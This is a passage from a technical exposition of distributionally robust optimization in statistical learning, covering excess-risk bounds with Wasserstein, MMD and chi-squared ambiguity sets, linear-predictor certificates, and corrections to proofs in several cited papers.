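| Estimate for the chosen hypothesis minus estimate for $h^*$ | At most 0 | At most 0 |
| Estimate for $h^*$ minus its true loss | Small by Hoeffding's inequality | Grows with the size of the set |

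The robust method overestimates the risk of every hypothesis at once, including $h^*$, and its excess-risk bound depends on the size of the overestimate at $h^*$.

### Wasserstein balls

Suppose $\mathcal A$ is a $W_1$ ball of radius ρ around $P_N$ that contains P. By the triangle inequality, every Q in the ball satisfies $W_1(Q,P)\le2\rho$. If the loss of $h^*$ has Lipschitz constant $L^*$, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem gives $\bar R(h^*)-R(h^*)\le2\rho L^*$. For light-tailed P and the radius $\rho_N(\delta)$ from Fournier and Guillin's concentration inequality, the excess risk is therefore at most $2L^*\rho_N(\delta)$ with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound shrinks like $N^{-1/\max(d,2)}$.

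This bound still works for some classes on which ERM fails. One example uses the same losses $\ell_\omega(x,y)=(1-y\sin(\omega x))/2$ with x uniform on [0, 1], but the label is +1 with probability 0.7. The best parameter is then about 2.33, with a true loss of about 0.355. ERM can still push the training loss towards zero with an enormous ω, but sin(ωx) then averages to almost zero over the interval, so the true loss is about 0.5. The excess risk of ERM therefore stays near 0.145 however large the sample is. The best loss has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.17, so the robust estimator's excess risk is at most 2.33ρ, which is 0.023 at a radius of 0.01 and goes to zero as the radius does.

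This doesn't give a rate that holds for every distribution, because $L^*$ can be arbitrarily large. When the label is the sign of sin(1000x), for example, the best loss has a Lipschitz constant of about 500, and the bound on the excess risk exceeds 1 until the radius falls below 0.001. But nothing in the proof requires the comparison to be with the best hypothesis. On the event that the ball contains P,

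$$R(\hat h_{\rm rob})\ \le\ \min_{h\in H}\big\{R(h)+2\rho\,\mathrm{Lip}(\ell_h)\big\}.$$

Here the hypothesis ω = 0 has a constant loss of 1/2, so the robust estimator's true loss is at most 1/2 whenever the radius is large enough for the Wasserstein ball to contain P. Enlarging the hypothesis class cannot increase the right-hand side of the bound.

In high dimensions the $W_1$ bound is weak. In the running example with d = 11 and N = 10,000, Fournier's explicit constants gave a radius of 0.80, so the theorem guarantees an excess risk of at most $1.6L^*$. The statistician would get a better guarantee by ignoring her data and minimising the maximum loss over the unit cube. Her ambiguity set would then contain every distribution on the cube, including P. Since the cube has diameter 1 in this distance, the maximum loss of $h^*$ exceeds its true loss by at most $L^*$, so the same theorem bounds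 her excess risk by $L^*$. Zeng and Lam recommend the $W_1$ version only where the complexity of the class matters more than the slow rate.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The exponent 1/d arises because $W_1$ compares two distributions on every 1-Lipschitz function. Zeng and Lam's main specialisation uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares distributions on far fewer functions.

Let k be a kernel with feature map Φ, as before, but now on whole data points z. The functions $f(z)=\langle f,\Phi(z)\rangle$ form the kernel function space, in full the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and the norm $\|f\|_k$ is the length of the vector f. The discrepancy between two distributions is the largest difference in mean over functions of norm at most 1:

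$$\mathrm{MMD}(Q,Q')=\sup_{\|f\|_k\le1}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[f]-\mathbb{E}_{Q'}[f]=\|\mu_Q-\mu_{Q'}\|,\qquad \mu_Q=\mathbb{E}_Q[\Phi(z)].$$

The second equality holds because $\mathbb{E}_Q[f]=\langle f,\mu_Q\rangle$, and the unit vector that best separates two points lies along the line between them. So MMD is the distance between two mean feature vectors. With the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|z-z'\|^2/\sigma^2)$, two point masses at distance σ have an MMD of about 1.12, and the MMD between two distributions never exceeds √2, however far apart they are.

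Suppose every feature vector has length at most K, as holds with K = 1 for the Gaussian kernel. The empirical mean vector $\mu_{P_N}$ averages N independent vectors of length at most K, so its mean squared distance from $\mu_P$ is at most $K^2/N$ and its mean distance at most $K/\sqrt N$. Replacing one sample moves the average by at most 2K/N, and McDiarmid's inequality turns this into an allowance for confidence. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ball therefore contains P if

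$$\rho=\frac{K}{\sqrt N}\Big(1+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\Big).$$

Zeng and Lam take this inequality from *Minimax Estimation of Kernel Mean Embeddings* (Tolstikhin, Sriperumbudur and Muandet, 2016). Its main result is that, for a broad family of kernels including the Gaussian, no estimate of $\mu_P$ converges faster than $1/\sqrt N$ uniformly over distributions, even if P has an infinitely smooth density. So centring the ball on a different estimate would not allow a radius of smaller order.

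If the loss of $h^*$ lies in the kernel function space with norm at most M, the rest of the proof goes as it did for $W_1$. Every Q in the ball is within 2ρ of P, and the difference in expected loss is an inner product, so

$$\bar R(h^*)-R(h^*)=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal A}\langle\ell_{h^*},\mu_Q-\mu_P\rangle\le2M\rho.$$

The excess risk is thus at most 2Mρ with probability at least 1 − δ. For K = M = 1, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the radius is about 0.034 and the excess risk is at most 0.069. Neither formula involves d. Four times as much data halves the radius and the excess-risk bound, whereas halving the $W_1$ radius in eleven dimensions required 2,048 times as much.

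The condition on M is much stricter than the Lipschitz condition it replaces. For the Gaussian kernel, functions of norm at most 1 have Lipschitz constant at most √2/σ, so M must be at least $\sigma L^*/\sqrt2$ if the best loss has Lipschitz constant $L^*$. Most Lipschitz functions have no finite norm. As Zeng and Lam point out, the Gaussian kernel space contains no nonzero polynomial if the sample space has nonempty interior. This excludes the squared error of a linear model, which is a quadratic polynomial in the features and the label.

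For losses outside the space, they approximate $\ell_{h^*}$ by a kernel function g of norm at most B. The approximation error enters the bound twice, once under Q and once under P, and the norm of g replaces M. For the Gaussian kernel on the unit cube, and a best loss with square-integrable derivatives up to order d, the result is

$$R(\hat h_{\rm rob})-R(h^*)\le2\inf_{B\ge1}\Big\{C(\log B)^{-d/16}+\frac{B}{\sqrt N}\Big(1+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\Big)\Big\}.$$

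Choosing $B=\sqrt N(\log N)^{-d/16}$ gives a rate of $(\log N)^{-d/16}$. (Zeng and Lam print the exponent as −16/d, but the substitution gives −d/16.) With d = 11, the sample size must grow from 10,000 to about 90 billion to halve $(\log N)^{-d/16}$. The rate is faster in higher dimensions only because the theorem then assumes more derivatives. Zeng and Lam call the rate "rather slow" and attribute it to the general approximation result, which uses no special structure of the loss.

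### Chi-squared balls on finite supports

A chi-squared ball also gives a rate of $1/\sqrt N$, but only when P is supported on finitely many points. Let P put probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_m$ on m points, and let $\hat p_i$ be the fraction of samples at point i. Zeng and Lam measure the divergence of Q from $P_N$ by

$$D(Q\,\|\,P_N)=\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{(q_i-\hat p_i)^2}{q_i}.$$

At Q = P, N times this sum is Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which for large N has approximately a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. They therefore set the radius, in units of divergence, to

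$$\eta=\frac1N\Big(m+2\log(4/\delta)+2\sqrt{m\log(4/\delta)}\Big).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from $P_N$ to any Q in the ball changes the expected loss of $h^*$ by at most √η times its largest absolute value. Hoeffding's inequality covers the step from $P_N$ to P. The excess risk is then at most

$$\|\ell_{h^*}\|_\infty\Big(\sqrt\eta+\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)/N}\Big).$$

For m = 10, δ = 0.05, N = 10,000 and a best loss between 0 and 1, this comes to about 0.084. But the theorem requires

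$$N\ \ge\ \frac{10^6\,m^2}{p_{\min}^3\,\delta^2}.$$

If the smallest probability is 0.05, the right-hand side is $3.2\times10^{14}$. Whenever the theorem applies, its bound on the excess risk is below one part in a million.

This number is enormous because the proof requires the error in the chi-squared approximation to be at most δ/4 and uses a crude bound on that error. Markov's inequality avoids the approximation. Pearson's statistic has mean exactly m − 1 for every N, so it exceeds 360 with probability at most 9/360 = 0.025. A radius of 360/N is then large enough, provided every support point has appeared in the sample, which is virtually certain here. The excess-risk bound at N = 10,000 becomes about 0.22, which is looser than 0.084 but valid.

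This repair is unavailable for continuous P, because no chi-squared ball around the empirical distribution contains P. Zeng and Lam suggest centring the ball on a smoothed estimate and leave the analysis to future work. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) instead smooths the divergence by combining Kullback–Leibler divergence with Wasserstein distance or the related Lévy–Prokhorov distance. On a compact sample space, with very few conditions on the loss, the probability that any hypothesis has a worst-case loss below its true loss decays exponentially in N, at a rate the statistician sets in advance. This upper-bound guarantee uses a divergence radius that stays fixed as N grows, so the worst-case loss of $h^*$ generally stays above its true loss, and the guarantee does not imply that excess risk vanishes.

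### What still depends on the class

Zeng and Lam acknowledge that their bound still uses a uniformity argument, which enters through the distance. The radius has to exceed the largest gap between true and empirical means over the unit ball of the kernel space, just as the $W_1$ radius has to exceed the largest gap over all 1-Lipschitz functions. Scaling the unit ball by M makes it large enough to contain the best loss. So ERM needs uniform convergence over the losses in the class, while the MMD estimator needs it over all functions in the kernel space with norm at most M, and either collection can be larger.

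Suppose the losses in the class are exactly the kernel functions of norm at most 20, and the best of them has norm 1. With the numbers used above, a uniform bound over the class limits the excess risk of ERM to 1.4, while the bound for the robust estimator is 0.069. The robust bound would stay the same if the class contained losses of unlimited norm, as long as $h^*$ remained the best.

Suppose instead that the class has only two hypotheses, with losses between 0 and 1. The finite-class bound for ERM is about 0.030, less than half the robust method's 0.069. ERM keeps the better guarantee until the class has about 500 million hypotheses. More generally, Zeng and Lam explain that if all the losses in the class lie well inside the kernel ball of radius M, the robust method controls many functions that could never have been chosen.

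A larger class can contain a new best hypothesis with a larger norm, so the bound on the excess risk can rise. Zeng and Lam therefore describe the dependence on the class as minimal rather than absent. The statistician usually cannot evaluate the bound, since M depends on the unknown $h^*$. She can still run the method, because the radius depends only on K, N and δ. To compute a guarantee without knowing $h^*$, she would have to bound the norm over the whole class, as Zeng and Lam concede.

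The case for the robust method is stronger when the test distribution P′ differs from the training distribution P. The same proof holds if the ball contains P′, so the MMD radius must grow by the shift MMD(P, P′). The excess risk on the test distribution is then at most 2M times the new radius, which is about 0.27 for a shift of 0.1 and M = 1. The usual argument for ERM multiplies the shift by the largest norm in the class, which gives 2 for the class of norm 20 before any sampling error. However, setting the robust method's radius requires knowing a bound on the shift.

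### Staib and Jegelka's uniform bound

MMD balls entered the subject with Staib and Jegelka (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*. They used the balls mainly to prove bounds that hold for every member of a class. Their starting point is that, for any loss in the kernel function space,

$$\bar R(h)\ \le\ R_N(h)+\rho\,\|\ell_h\|_k.$$

The proof lets the mean vector range over all vectors within ρ of $\mu_{P_N}$, so the largest inner product with $\ell_h$ is exactly the right-hand side. Some of these vectors are not the mean of any probability distribution, so the true worst case can be smaller than the right-hand side. Zeng and Lam describe the robust and penalised problems as equivalent, but the general result is only this inequality.

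The difference hardly matters for the excess risk. If the ball contains P, then $R_N(h)+\rho\|\ell_h\|_k$ is at least R(h) for every h, and for $h^*$ it is at most $R(h^*)+2M\rho$. The three-term split therefore gives the same bound for an estimator that minimises the penalised training loss. It is important that the penalty is on the norm of the loss rather than the norm of the predictor, which ordinary kernel methods penalise.

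The exact worst case can also be computed. In *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhu, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2020) derive a dual problem that searches over kernel functions instead of distributions. The dual bounds the worst case from above because, if a constant $a$ plus a kernel function $f$ lies above the loss at every point, then the expected loss under any $Q$ in the ball is at most $a+\frac1N\sum_i f(z_i)+\rho\|f\|_k$. The loss need not belong to the kernel space. Zeng and Lam used this dual in their experiment.

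Staib and Jegelka apply their inequality to kernel ridge regression, which fits a kernel function f to a target g by squared error. They assume that the labels are exactly g(x), so the loss $(f-g)^2$ is a function of x alone. The square of a function in a Gaussian kernel space may fall outside that space, but they prove that it belongs to the space of a slightly narrower Gaussian kernel, with norm at most the square of the original norm. If f and g both have norm at most Λ, the loss has norm at most 4Λ². With probability at least 1 − δ, every such f then satisfies

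$$R(f)\le R_N(f)+\frac{8\Lambda^2}{\sqrt N}\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac12\log(1/\delta)}\Big).$$

For Λ = 1, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.18. The textbook bound differs only by a factor of one half in front of the square root and gives 0.13. So the robust argument recovers the classical result with a slightly worse constant.

In both, Λ must bound the norm of every candidate, and doubling it quadruples the added term even if the best predictor stays the same. Zeng and Lam argue that, because the fitted f depends on the data, a bound of this kind needs either such a supremum or an average over the fitted f. This is a little unfair to the earlier paper, because when the ball contains P, the inequality with each loss's own norm already holds for all the losses at once. Staib and Jegelka use that form to propose a new penalty on the norm of f². When well tuned, this penalty gave a lower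 true loss than the usual one in a one-dimensional simulation. Zeng and Lam add a step that uses the optimality of the robust estimator to turn a bound on each hypothesis into a comparison with the best one.

### A simulation with a constant best loss

Zeng and Lam test MMD balls on a problem with d = 5, averaging over 500 trials. The loss is

$$\ell_\theta(z)=\tfrac12\|\theta-v\|^2+z^\top(\theta-v),$$

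where z is uniform on the cube $[-B,B]^5$ and the learner knows the vector v. Since z has mean zero, the true loss is $\tfrac12\|\theta-v\|^2$ and the best parameter is θ = v. ERM chooses $v-\bar z$, where $\bar z$ is the sample mean, so its excess risk is $\tfrac12\|\bar z\|^2$. For N = 200 and B = 100, this averages about 42 if θ is unconstrained. They report an excess risk of order 10 for ERM and below $10^{-20}$ for the robust estimator.

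The gap is so large because the loss at θ = v is zero for every z. The worst-case loss of $h^*$ is therefore also zero, and M = 0. Once the ball contains P, every other θ has a positive worst-case loss, so the robust estimator equals v exactly. With N = 50 and B = 1, the excess risk is numerically zero at all tested radii from 0.5 to 1. The theorem prescribes a radius of 0.49 for δ = 0.05.

This experiment confirms the theorem in its most favourable case but gives little evidence about ordinary problems, where the best loss varies with the data. A learner who knows v could also choose it without any data. For the main comparison, Zeng and Lam picked the best radius from a grid, which a statistician could not do without knowing the true loss. They present the experiment as a check on the theory, not as a guide to choosing the radius.

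The design comes from *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016), which used divergence balls in 50 dimensions and called the design "a simple setting favorable to" its method. The paper's theoretical example of a robust estimator beating ERM has the same feature. The data take the values −1, 0 and 1, the task is to estimate the median, and the loss $|\theta-x|-|x|$ is zero for every x at the best θ. The paper proves an excess risk of order log N/N for the robust estimator, while for a suitable distribution at each N, ERM has an excess risk of at least $1/\sqrt N$ with probability at least 0.088.

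For smooth problems, Lam had already proved a result in the opposite direction. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) considers a fixed number of parameters, a growing sample, and an estimator that depends smoothly on both the data and the radius. If the radius tends to zero, then in the limit no robust or regularised estimator has a smaller mean excess risk than ERM, or a smaller mean of any increasing convex function of the excess risk. Robustness only adds bias and variability. In these problems ERM's excess risk is of order $1/N$, well below the $1/\sqrt N$ in Zeng and Lam's bound. So a bound that depends only on the best hypothesis can hold for an estimator that does no better than ERM, or does worse.

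The simulation escapes this result because its robust estimator does not depend smoothly on the radius. This is easiest to see with a $W_1$ ball and Euclidean distance, letting z range over the whole space. The loss is linear in z with Lipschitz constant $\|\theta-v\|$, so the worst-case loss is

$$\tfrac12\|\theta-v\|^2+\bar z^\top(\theta-v)+\rho\,\|\theta-v\|.$$

Its minimiser moves straight from $v-\bar z$ towards $v$ as ρ grows, reaches $v$ at $\rho=\|\bar z\|$ and stays there. Zeng and Lam write that they know of no earlier theory that explains why the excess risk drops sharply and then stays flat. In this variant, a line of algebra explains it without requiring the ball to contain P. For N = 50 and B = 1, $\|\bar z\|$ is typically about 0.18. By the nearest-sample argument, a $W_1$ ball must have a radius of at least 0.38 to contain P, so a radius can be too small for the ball to contain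 P and still usually give the best parameter.

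## A square-root radius for linear predictors

The worst-case loss can bound the true loss even when the ball doesn't contain P. After proving their slow bound, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues remark that the concentration inequality they used is "too powerful for our purposes". A ball containing P must control all 1-Lipschitz functions, but the losses of linear predictors are a far smaller class, and a radius of roughly 1/√N is enough to bound their true values in any fixed dimension.

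### The worst-case loss as a norm penalty

Let each data point consist of n = d − 1 features x and a label y. A linear classifier with weights w predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, and its loss is φ(y⟨w, x⟩), where φ is a convex function of one variable with Lipschitz constant L. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − t) and the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-t})$ both have L = 1. The distance between two labelled points is

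$$\|x-x'\|+\kappa\,\mathbf 1\{y\ne y'\},$$

where κ is the cost of changing a label. Take κ to be infinite for now, so that only the features can move.

The dual norm of w is the most that the prediction can change when x moves by one unit:

$$\|w\|_*=\max_{\|u\|\le1}\langle w,u\rangle.$$

As a function of x, the loss is therefore convex with Lipschitz constant $L\|w\|_*$, and the equality for convex Lipschitz losses gives

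$$\sup_{W_1(Q,P_N)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi(y\langle w,x\rangle)]=R_N(w)+\rho L\|w\|_*.$$

If we measure how far x moves by Euclidean distance, the penalty is the Euclidean length of w. If we measure it by the largest change in any coordinate, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the lasso.

The equality requires that the distributions in the ball be allowed to place features anywhere in $\mathbb{R}^n$, although P itself may have bounded support. For example, if the features are pixel intensities and the ball includes only distributions that keep them between 0 and 1, the worst-case loss can be smaller than the formula gives. The theorem below does not cover that smaller value.

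For regression, the loss is φ(⟨w, x⟩ − y), and the label can change as well as the features. If the distance is a norm on all d coordinates of (x, y), the penalty becomes $\rho L\|(w,-1)\|_*$. For the distance $\|x-x'\|+\kappa|y-y'|$, this dual norm is the larger of $\|w\|_*$ and 1/κ. The formula applies to quantile regression, where L is the larger of τ and 1 − τ for the τ-quantile. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) proves a certificate for all its linear predictors at once with a radius of order $1/\sqrt N$.

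Squared error has no finite Lipschitz constant, so guarantees for Lipschitz losses do not cover it, as Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*. For a $W_2$ ball with infinite κ, the worst-case squared loss is $(\sqrt{R_N(w)}+\rho\|w\|_*)^2$.

### The cost of changing a label

When κ is finite, the worst-case loss of a classifier can exceed the formula's value. Suppose a classifier with $\|w\|_*=1$ has y⟨w, x⟩ = 1 at every training point. Its hinge loss is 0 at each of these points, and with ρ = 0.1 the formula gives 0.1. But if changing a label counts as a transport distance of 0.5, the same radius allows 20 percent of the labels to change. Each change raises the loss at that point from 0 to 2, so the worst-case loss is 0.4.

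The formula stays exact if κ is at least twice the norm of every training input, because changing a label then never raises the loss by more than moving the features the same transport distance can. For smaller κ, the worst-case loss is at least the formula's value. The proof of the certificate needs only this inequality, although Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues write an equality at this step.

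When κ is infinite, which gives ordinary norm-penalised classification, every distribution in the ball has exactly the label proportions of the sample. If P gives each label probability 1/2 and 20,050 of 40,000 training labels are positive, then no ball contains P, however large its radius. In regression with a continuous label, this happens for every sample. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues call the underlying model counterintuitive because it treats every label outside the training set as impossible. A coverage argument therefore can never produce a certificate for such balls, however much data the statistician has.

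### From the certificate to a grid

Their Theorem 4.6 restricts the weights to a set $\mathcal W$. Every w in it must satisfy $\|w\|_*\ge b$ for some b > 0, and any two weight vectors in it may differ by at most B in each coordinate. P must have light tails, with constants a and A as in the slow bound. The certificate then holds for all w in $\mathcal W$ at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, for any radius of at least

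$$\rho=\frac{2B}{b\sqrt N}\left[M_n\,n\,A+\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac n2\log N+\log(c_3/\delta)}{c_4}}\,\right].$$

The constants $c_3$ and $c_4$ depend only on a and A. The factor $M_n$ is the largest dual norm of a coordinate vector and equals 1 for the usual norms. The appendix proves the theorem for classification and leaves regression to the reader as a minor modification.

By the closed form, the certificate holds for every w if

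$$R(w)-R_N(w)\le\rho L\|w\|_*\qquad\text{for all } w\in\mathcal W.$$

The proof replaces $\|w\|_*$ by its lower bound b. It then suffices to show that the largest gap between true and training loss over $\mathcal W$ is at most ρLb, which is why the radius has b in its denominator. The rest is a standard uniform convergence proof that does not involve the Wasserstein ball.

The set $\mathcal W$ contains infinitely many weight vectors, so the proof uses a finite grid such that every $w$ in $\mathcal W$ lies within $B/\sqrt N$ of a grid point in each coordinate. Since $\mathcal W$ fits into a cube of side $B$, about $(\sqrt N)^n=N^{n/2}$ grid points are enough.

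Replacing w by the nearest grid point changes the prediction at x by at most $B/\sqrt N$ times $\|x\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the features, and changes the loss by at most L times that change. The rounding affects both the true loss and the training loss, so its total effect is about $2L(B/\sqrt N)\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|_1$. The proof bounds $\mathbb{E}\|x\|_1$ by $M_n n\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|$ and then by $M_n nA$, which gives the first term in the bracket.

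### The sub-Gaussian lemma and the union bound

The grid leaves a finite number of fixed hypotheses, but Hoeffding's inequality may not apply to them, because the features, and therefore the losses, can be unbounded. The appendix proves a substitute. Let f be any function that grows no faster than distance from some reference point. Then for t between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\big(|\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_{P_N}[f]|\ge t\big)\le c_3e^{-c_4Nt^2}.$$

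The proof of this lemma again uses Wasserstein distance, but in one dimension, because f(z) is a single number. The distribution of f(z) inherits P's light-tail constants a and A. Fournier and Guillin's inequality bounds the $W_1$ distance between this distribution and its empirical version, and in one dimension its exponent is $Nt^2$. The means of the two distributions differ by at most that distance. If f is bounded, the lemma reduces to Hoeffding's inequality, with $c_3=2$ and $c_4$ equal to 2 divided by the squared range of f.

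The last step is a union bound. The proof applies the lemma to the loss of each grid point, divided by LB, and once more to $\|x\|$ to control the rounding error in the sample. The total failure probability is at most

$$N^{n/2}\,c_3\,e^{-c_4Nt^2}.$$

Setting this equal to δ gives the square root in the bracket, divided by √N. The term (n/2) log N is the logarithm of the number of grid points, and $\log(c_3/\delta)$ comes from the required confidence level. The factor 2 in front of the square root is slack that simplifies the algebra in the proof.

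If every constant is one, n = 10 (so d = 11), N = 40,000 and δ = 0.05, then the rounding term is 10 and the square root is about 7.5. Multiplying their sum by 2/200 gives a radius of about 0.17. The radius that covers P, again with constants of one, is about 0.42. Quadrupling the sample reduces the first radius to 0.09 and the second only to 0.37.

These figures are useful only for comparing rates, not as actual radii. A is the mean of an exponential of a non-negative quantity, so it equals 1 only if all the data are at the reference point. If every input has norm 1, A is at least e, and this alone doubles the radius to 0.35. The theorem also requires at least $(16n/c_4)^2$ samples, or 25,600 here, which rules out the 10,000 samples of the running example. But the proof uses that condition only to keep t below 1, and with these constants about a hundred samples are enough for that. At N =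 10,000 the radius would be 0.34, compared with 0.48 for coverage.

### Repairs to the proof

As stated, the theorem is false for some sets $\mathcal W$. If $\mathcal W$ contains a single weight vector, no two members differ, so B and the radius can both be arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem would then imply that, with probability 95 percent, the training loss of a fixed hypothesis plus a negligible penalty is at least its true loss. For typical data this happens only about half the time.

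The error is in a step that the appendix does not spell out. For the lemma to apply, the loss divided by LB must grow no faster than distance. That requires $\|w\|_*\le B$, but the theorem bounds only the differences between weight vectors. Letting B bound the dual norms as well fixes the error. The ratio B/b is then at least 1, and a class cannot get a small radius merely by being small and far from the origin.

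Two other errors are less serious. The appendix replaces $\|x\|_1$ by the smaller $\|x\|$ when it bounds the rounding error in the sample. The slack factor of 2 covers the difference once N is at least $(M_nn)^2$, which is 100 in the example. The paper also computes A from the full distance between labelled points. With infinite κ, a point with the opposite label is infinitely far from the reference point, so A is infinite and the theorem is vacuous. But in classification the argument uses only the size of the features, so we can compute A from $\|x\|$ alone.

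### The number of hypotheses inside the radius

With ten features and 40,000 samples, the grid has about $200^{10}$, or $10^{23}$, hypotheses. The radius depends on the logarithm of this number, which is about 53. This is almost exactly the textbook covering-number argument for a class with k parameters, with the radius in place of the usual error term.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues write that their generalization bounds "do not rely on any notions of hypothesis complexity". This is true of the slow bound, whose radius does not depend on the hypothesis class. But the fast bound has n log N inside the square root, and n is exactly the VC dimension of linear classifiers without an intercept. They do say that the fast bound requires limits on the hypothesis space and that the upper limit is used to control the gap uniformly, but they do not describe the grid as a measure of complexity.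 The fast theorem gives no useful bound for the kernel classes that motivated the remark about infinite VC dimension, because their feature space can have infinitely many dimensions, which would make n infinite.

The theorem still has one advantage over the simplest standard bounds because it allows unbounded features and losses. The usual Rademacher bound assumes a bounded loss, as the paper notes.

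The paper's discussion gives the radius a rate of $\sqrt{(\log(1/\delta)+n\log N)/N}$. This leaves out the rounding term, which is linear in n and is the larger of the two terms in the example. A finer grid nearly removes the rounding term. With spacing B/N, the grid has $N^n$ points, so the logarithm of that number doubles, but the rounding error shrinks by a factor of √N. The table gives the radii for ten features and δ = 0.05, with all constants set to one and without the slack factor in the last row.

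| Radius | N = 40,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| To contain P | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Theorem of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.037 |
| Same argument with grid spacing B/N | 0.053 | 0.012 |

So the stated rate is right, although the stated radius does not achieve it when n is large.

The proof also implies an excess-risk bound that the paper does not make explicit. The lemma bounds deviations in both directions, so with the same probability the training loss of every w is within ρLb of its true loss. Let $w^*$ be the best weight vector in $\mathcal W$ and let κ be infinite. The worst-case loss of $w^*$ then exceeds its true loss by at most $\rho L(b+\|w^*\|_*)$. The excess risk of the robust estimator is at most $2\rho L\|w^*\|_*$, by the three-term split that Zeng and Lam use. A ball that contains P gives the same formula, but with a much larger ρ.

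This argument gives ERM over the same set guarantees that are at least as good. Its excess risk is at most twice the largest gap, or 2ρLb, and b is no larger than $\|w^*\|_*$. Its certificate is its training loss plus ρLb, which is never more than the smallest worst-case loss in $\mathcal W$. This doesn't show that ERM is the better method, because replacing $\|w\|_*$ by b in the proof removed any advantage of the norm penalty. A finer argument would have to use the fact that the gap is smaller for smaller weights.

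### Weights near zero

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues concede that the lower bound b is restrictive for classification. The radius is proportional to B/b, so if the weight norms range from 0.1 to 1, the radius of 0.17 becomes 1.7. The bound also makes it hard to keep the training problem convex. A convex set of weights with norms of at least b must lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin, so the statistician would need to know in advance, for example, that a particular feature has a positive weight. If she instead removes only a small ball around the origin, the training problem is no longer convex.

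She can avoid the computational difficulty by solving the unrestricted problem and then checking the norm of the solution. The theorem covers every w in $\mathcal W$, whether or not it minimises anything, so the certificate holds if the norm falls between limits that she fixed before seeing the data. But a large radius can push the solution to w = 0, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

For the hinge loss with inputs of norm at most r, the restriction turns out to be unnecessary. If $\|w\|_*\le1/r$, then y⟨w, x⟩ never exceeds 1, so the loss is exactly 1 − y⟨w, x⟩ and

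$$R(w)-R_N(w)=\Big\langle w,\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_ix_i-\mathbb{E}[yx]\Big\rangle\le\|w\|_*\,\Big\|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_ix_i-\mathbb{E}[yx]\Big\|.$$

The gap shrinks in proportion to the weights, just as the penalty does. A radius equal to the last norm therefore covers all these small weights at once, and with Euclidean distance that norm averages at most r/√N. The theorem can cover the larger weights with b = 1/r. This agrees with the paper's experiment, in which the radius needed fell roughly like 1/√N without any restriction on w.

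The paper says that the lower bound holds trivially in regression, because the vector (w, −1) always contains a −1. This is correct when the distance is a norm on features and label together. For example, with the distance $\|x-x'\|+\kappa|y-y'|$, we can take b = 1/κ, but this lower bound goes to zero as κ grows and disappears at infinite κ.

The restriction is then necessary. The hypothesis w = 0 has no penalty, but its loss φ(−y) still varies with the label, so its training loss falls below its true loss about half the time, whatever the radius. Classical regularised regression, which penalises only w, therefore has no uniform certificate over all weights in this framework, whereas hinge-loss classification does.

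The more general theory in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) still requires the parameters of linear models to stay at least some distance ω from zero. For linear regression, one of its constants is proportional to 1/ω², and another, which measures the size of the class, grows as the square root of the number of parameters.

### Absolute error and Rademacher complexity

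Chen and Paschalidis (2017), in *A Robust Learning Algorithm for Regression Models Using Distributionally Robust Optimization*, reach a square-root rate by a different route. They wanted to identify patients who receive unusually high radiation doses in CT scans, and chose absolute error because outliers affect it less than squared error. The closed form gives their estimator, which minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N|y_i-\langle w,x_i\rangle|+\rho\,\|(w,-1)\|_*.$$

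Suppose every data point has norm at most r and every allowed w satisfies $\|(w,-1)\|_*\le B$. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(\hat w)\le R_N(\hat w)+\frac{Br}{\sqrt N}\Big(2+\sqrt{8\log(2/\delta)}\Big).$$

For B = r = 1, N = 40,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.037. With about 5,500 samples, it is a tenth of Br. Neither n nor d appears in the term, and Chen and Paschalidis conclude that their method suits problems with hundreds of features.

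The radius does not appear in the inequality either. The proof bounds the Rademacher complexity of all the allowed losses, so the inequality would also hold for ERM over the same weights. For the radius, the paper still refers to the coverage argument and its rate of $N^{-1/d}$. Azizian and colleagues credit both papers with exact upper bounds at a radius of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, and attribute this to the explicit form of linear models. Getting such a bound from Chen and Paschalidis's result takes one more step, which is also the first step of the other proof. With Euclidean distance, $\|(w,-1)\|_*$ is at least 1, so if the radius equals the added term, the penalty is at least as large as that term and the worst-case loss is an exact upper bound.

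The complexity bound contains a mistake. To bound the signed sum $\sum\sigma_i\ell_w(z_i)$, the proof replaces every loss with the common upper bound $Br$, which leaves $Br\,|\sum\sigma_i|$. With two points and opposite signs, this expression is zero, but the signed sum is nonzero if the two losses differ. The theorem still holds for Euclidean distance, because the standard Rademacher argument for linear functions gives an added term that is no larger.

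It can fail for other distances. Suppose distance is the sum of absolute coordinate differences, so the dual norm is the largest absolute coordinate. Let x be one of n coordinate vectors, chosen uniformly, and let y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of x. Every data point then has norm 2. If the weights can take any values between −1 and 1, the dual norm of (w, −1) is always 1, so every w has the same penalty.

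With a billion features and 40,000 samples, almost every sample has a feature that no other sample has. The estimator can set the weight of each such feature to the label of its sample and set all other weights to zero. Its training loss is then almost zero, but its true loss is almost 1, well above the theorem's upper bound of about 0.074. The penalty cannot prevent this memorisation because the penalty is the same for every w.

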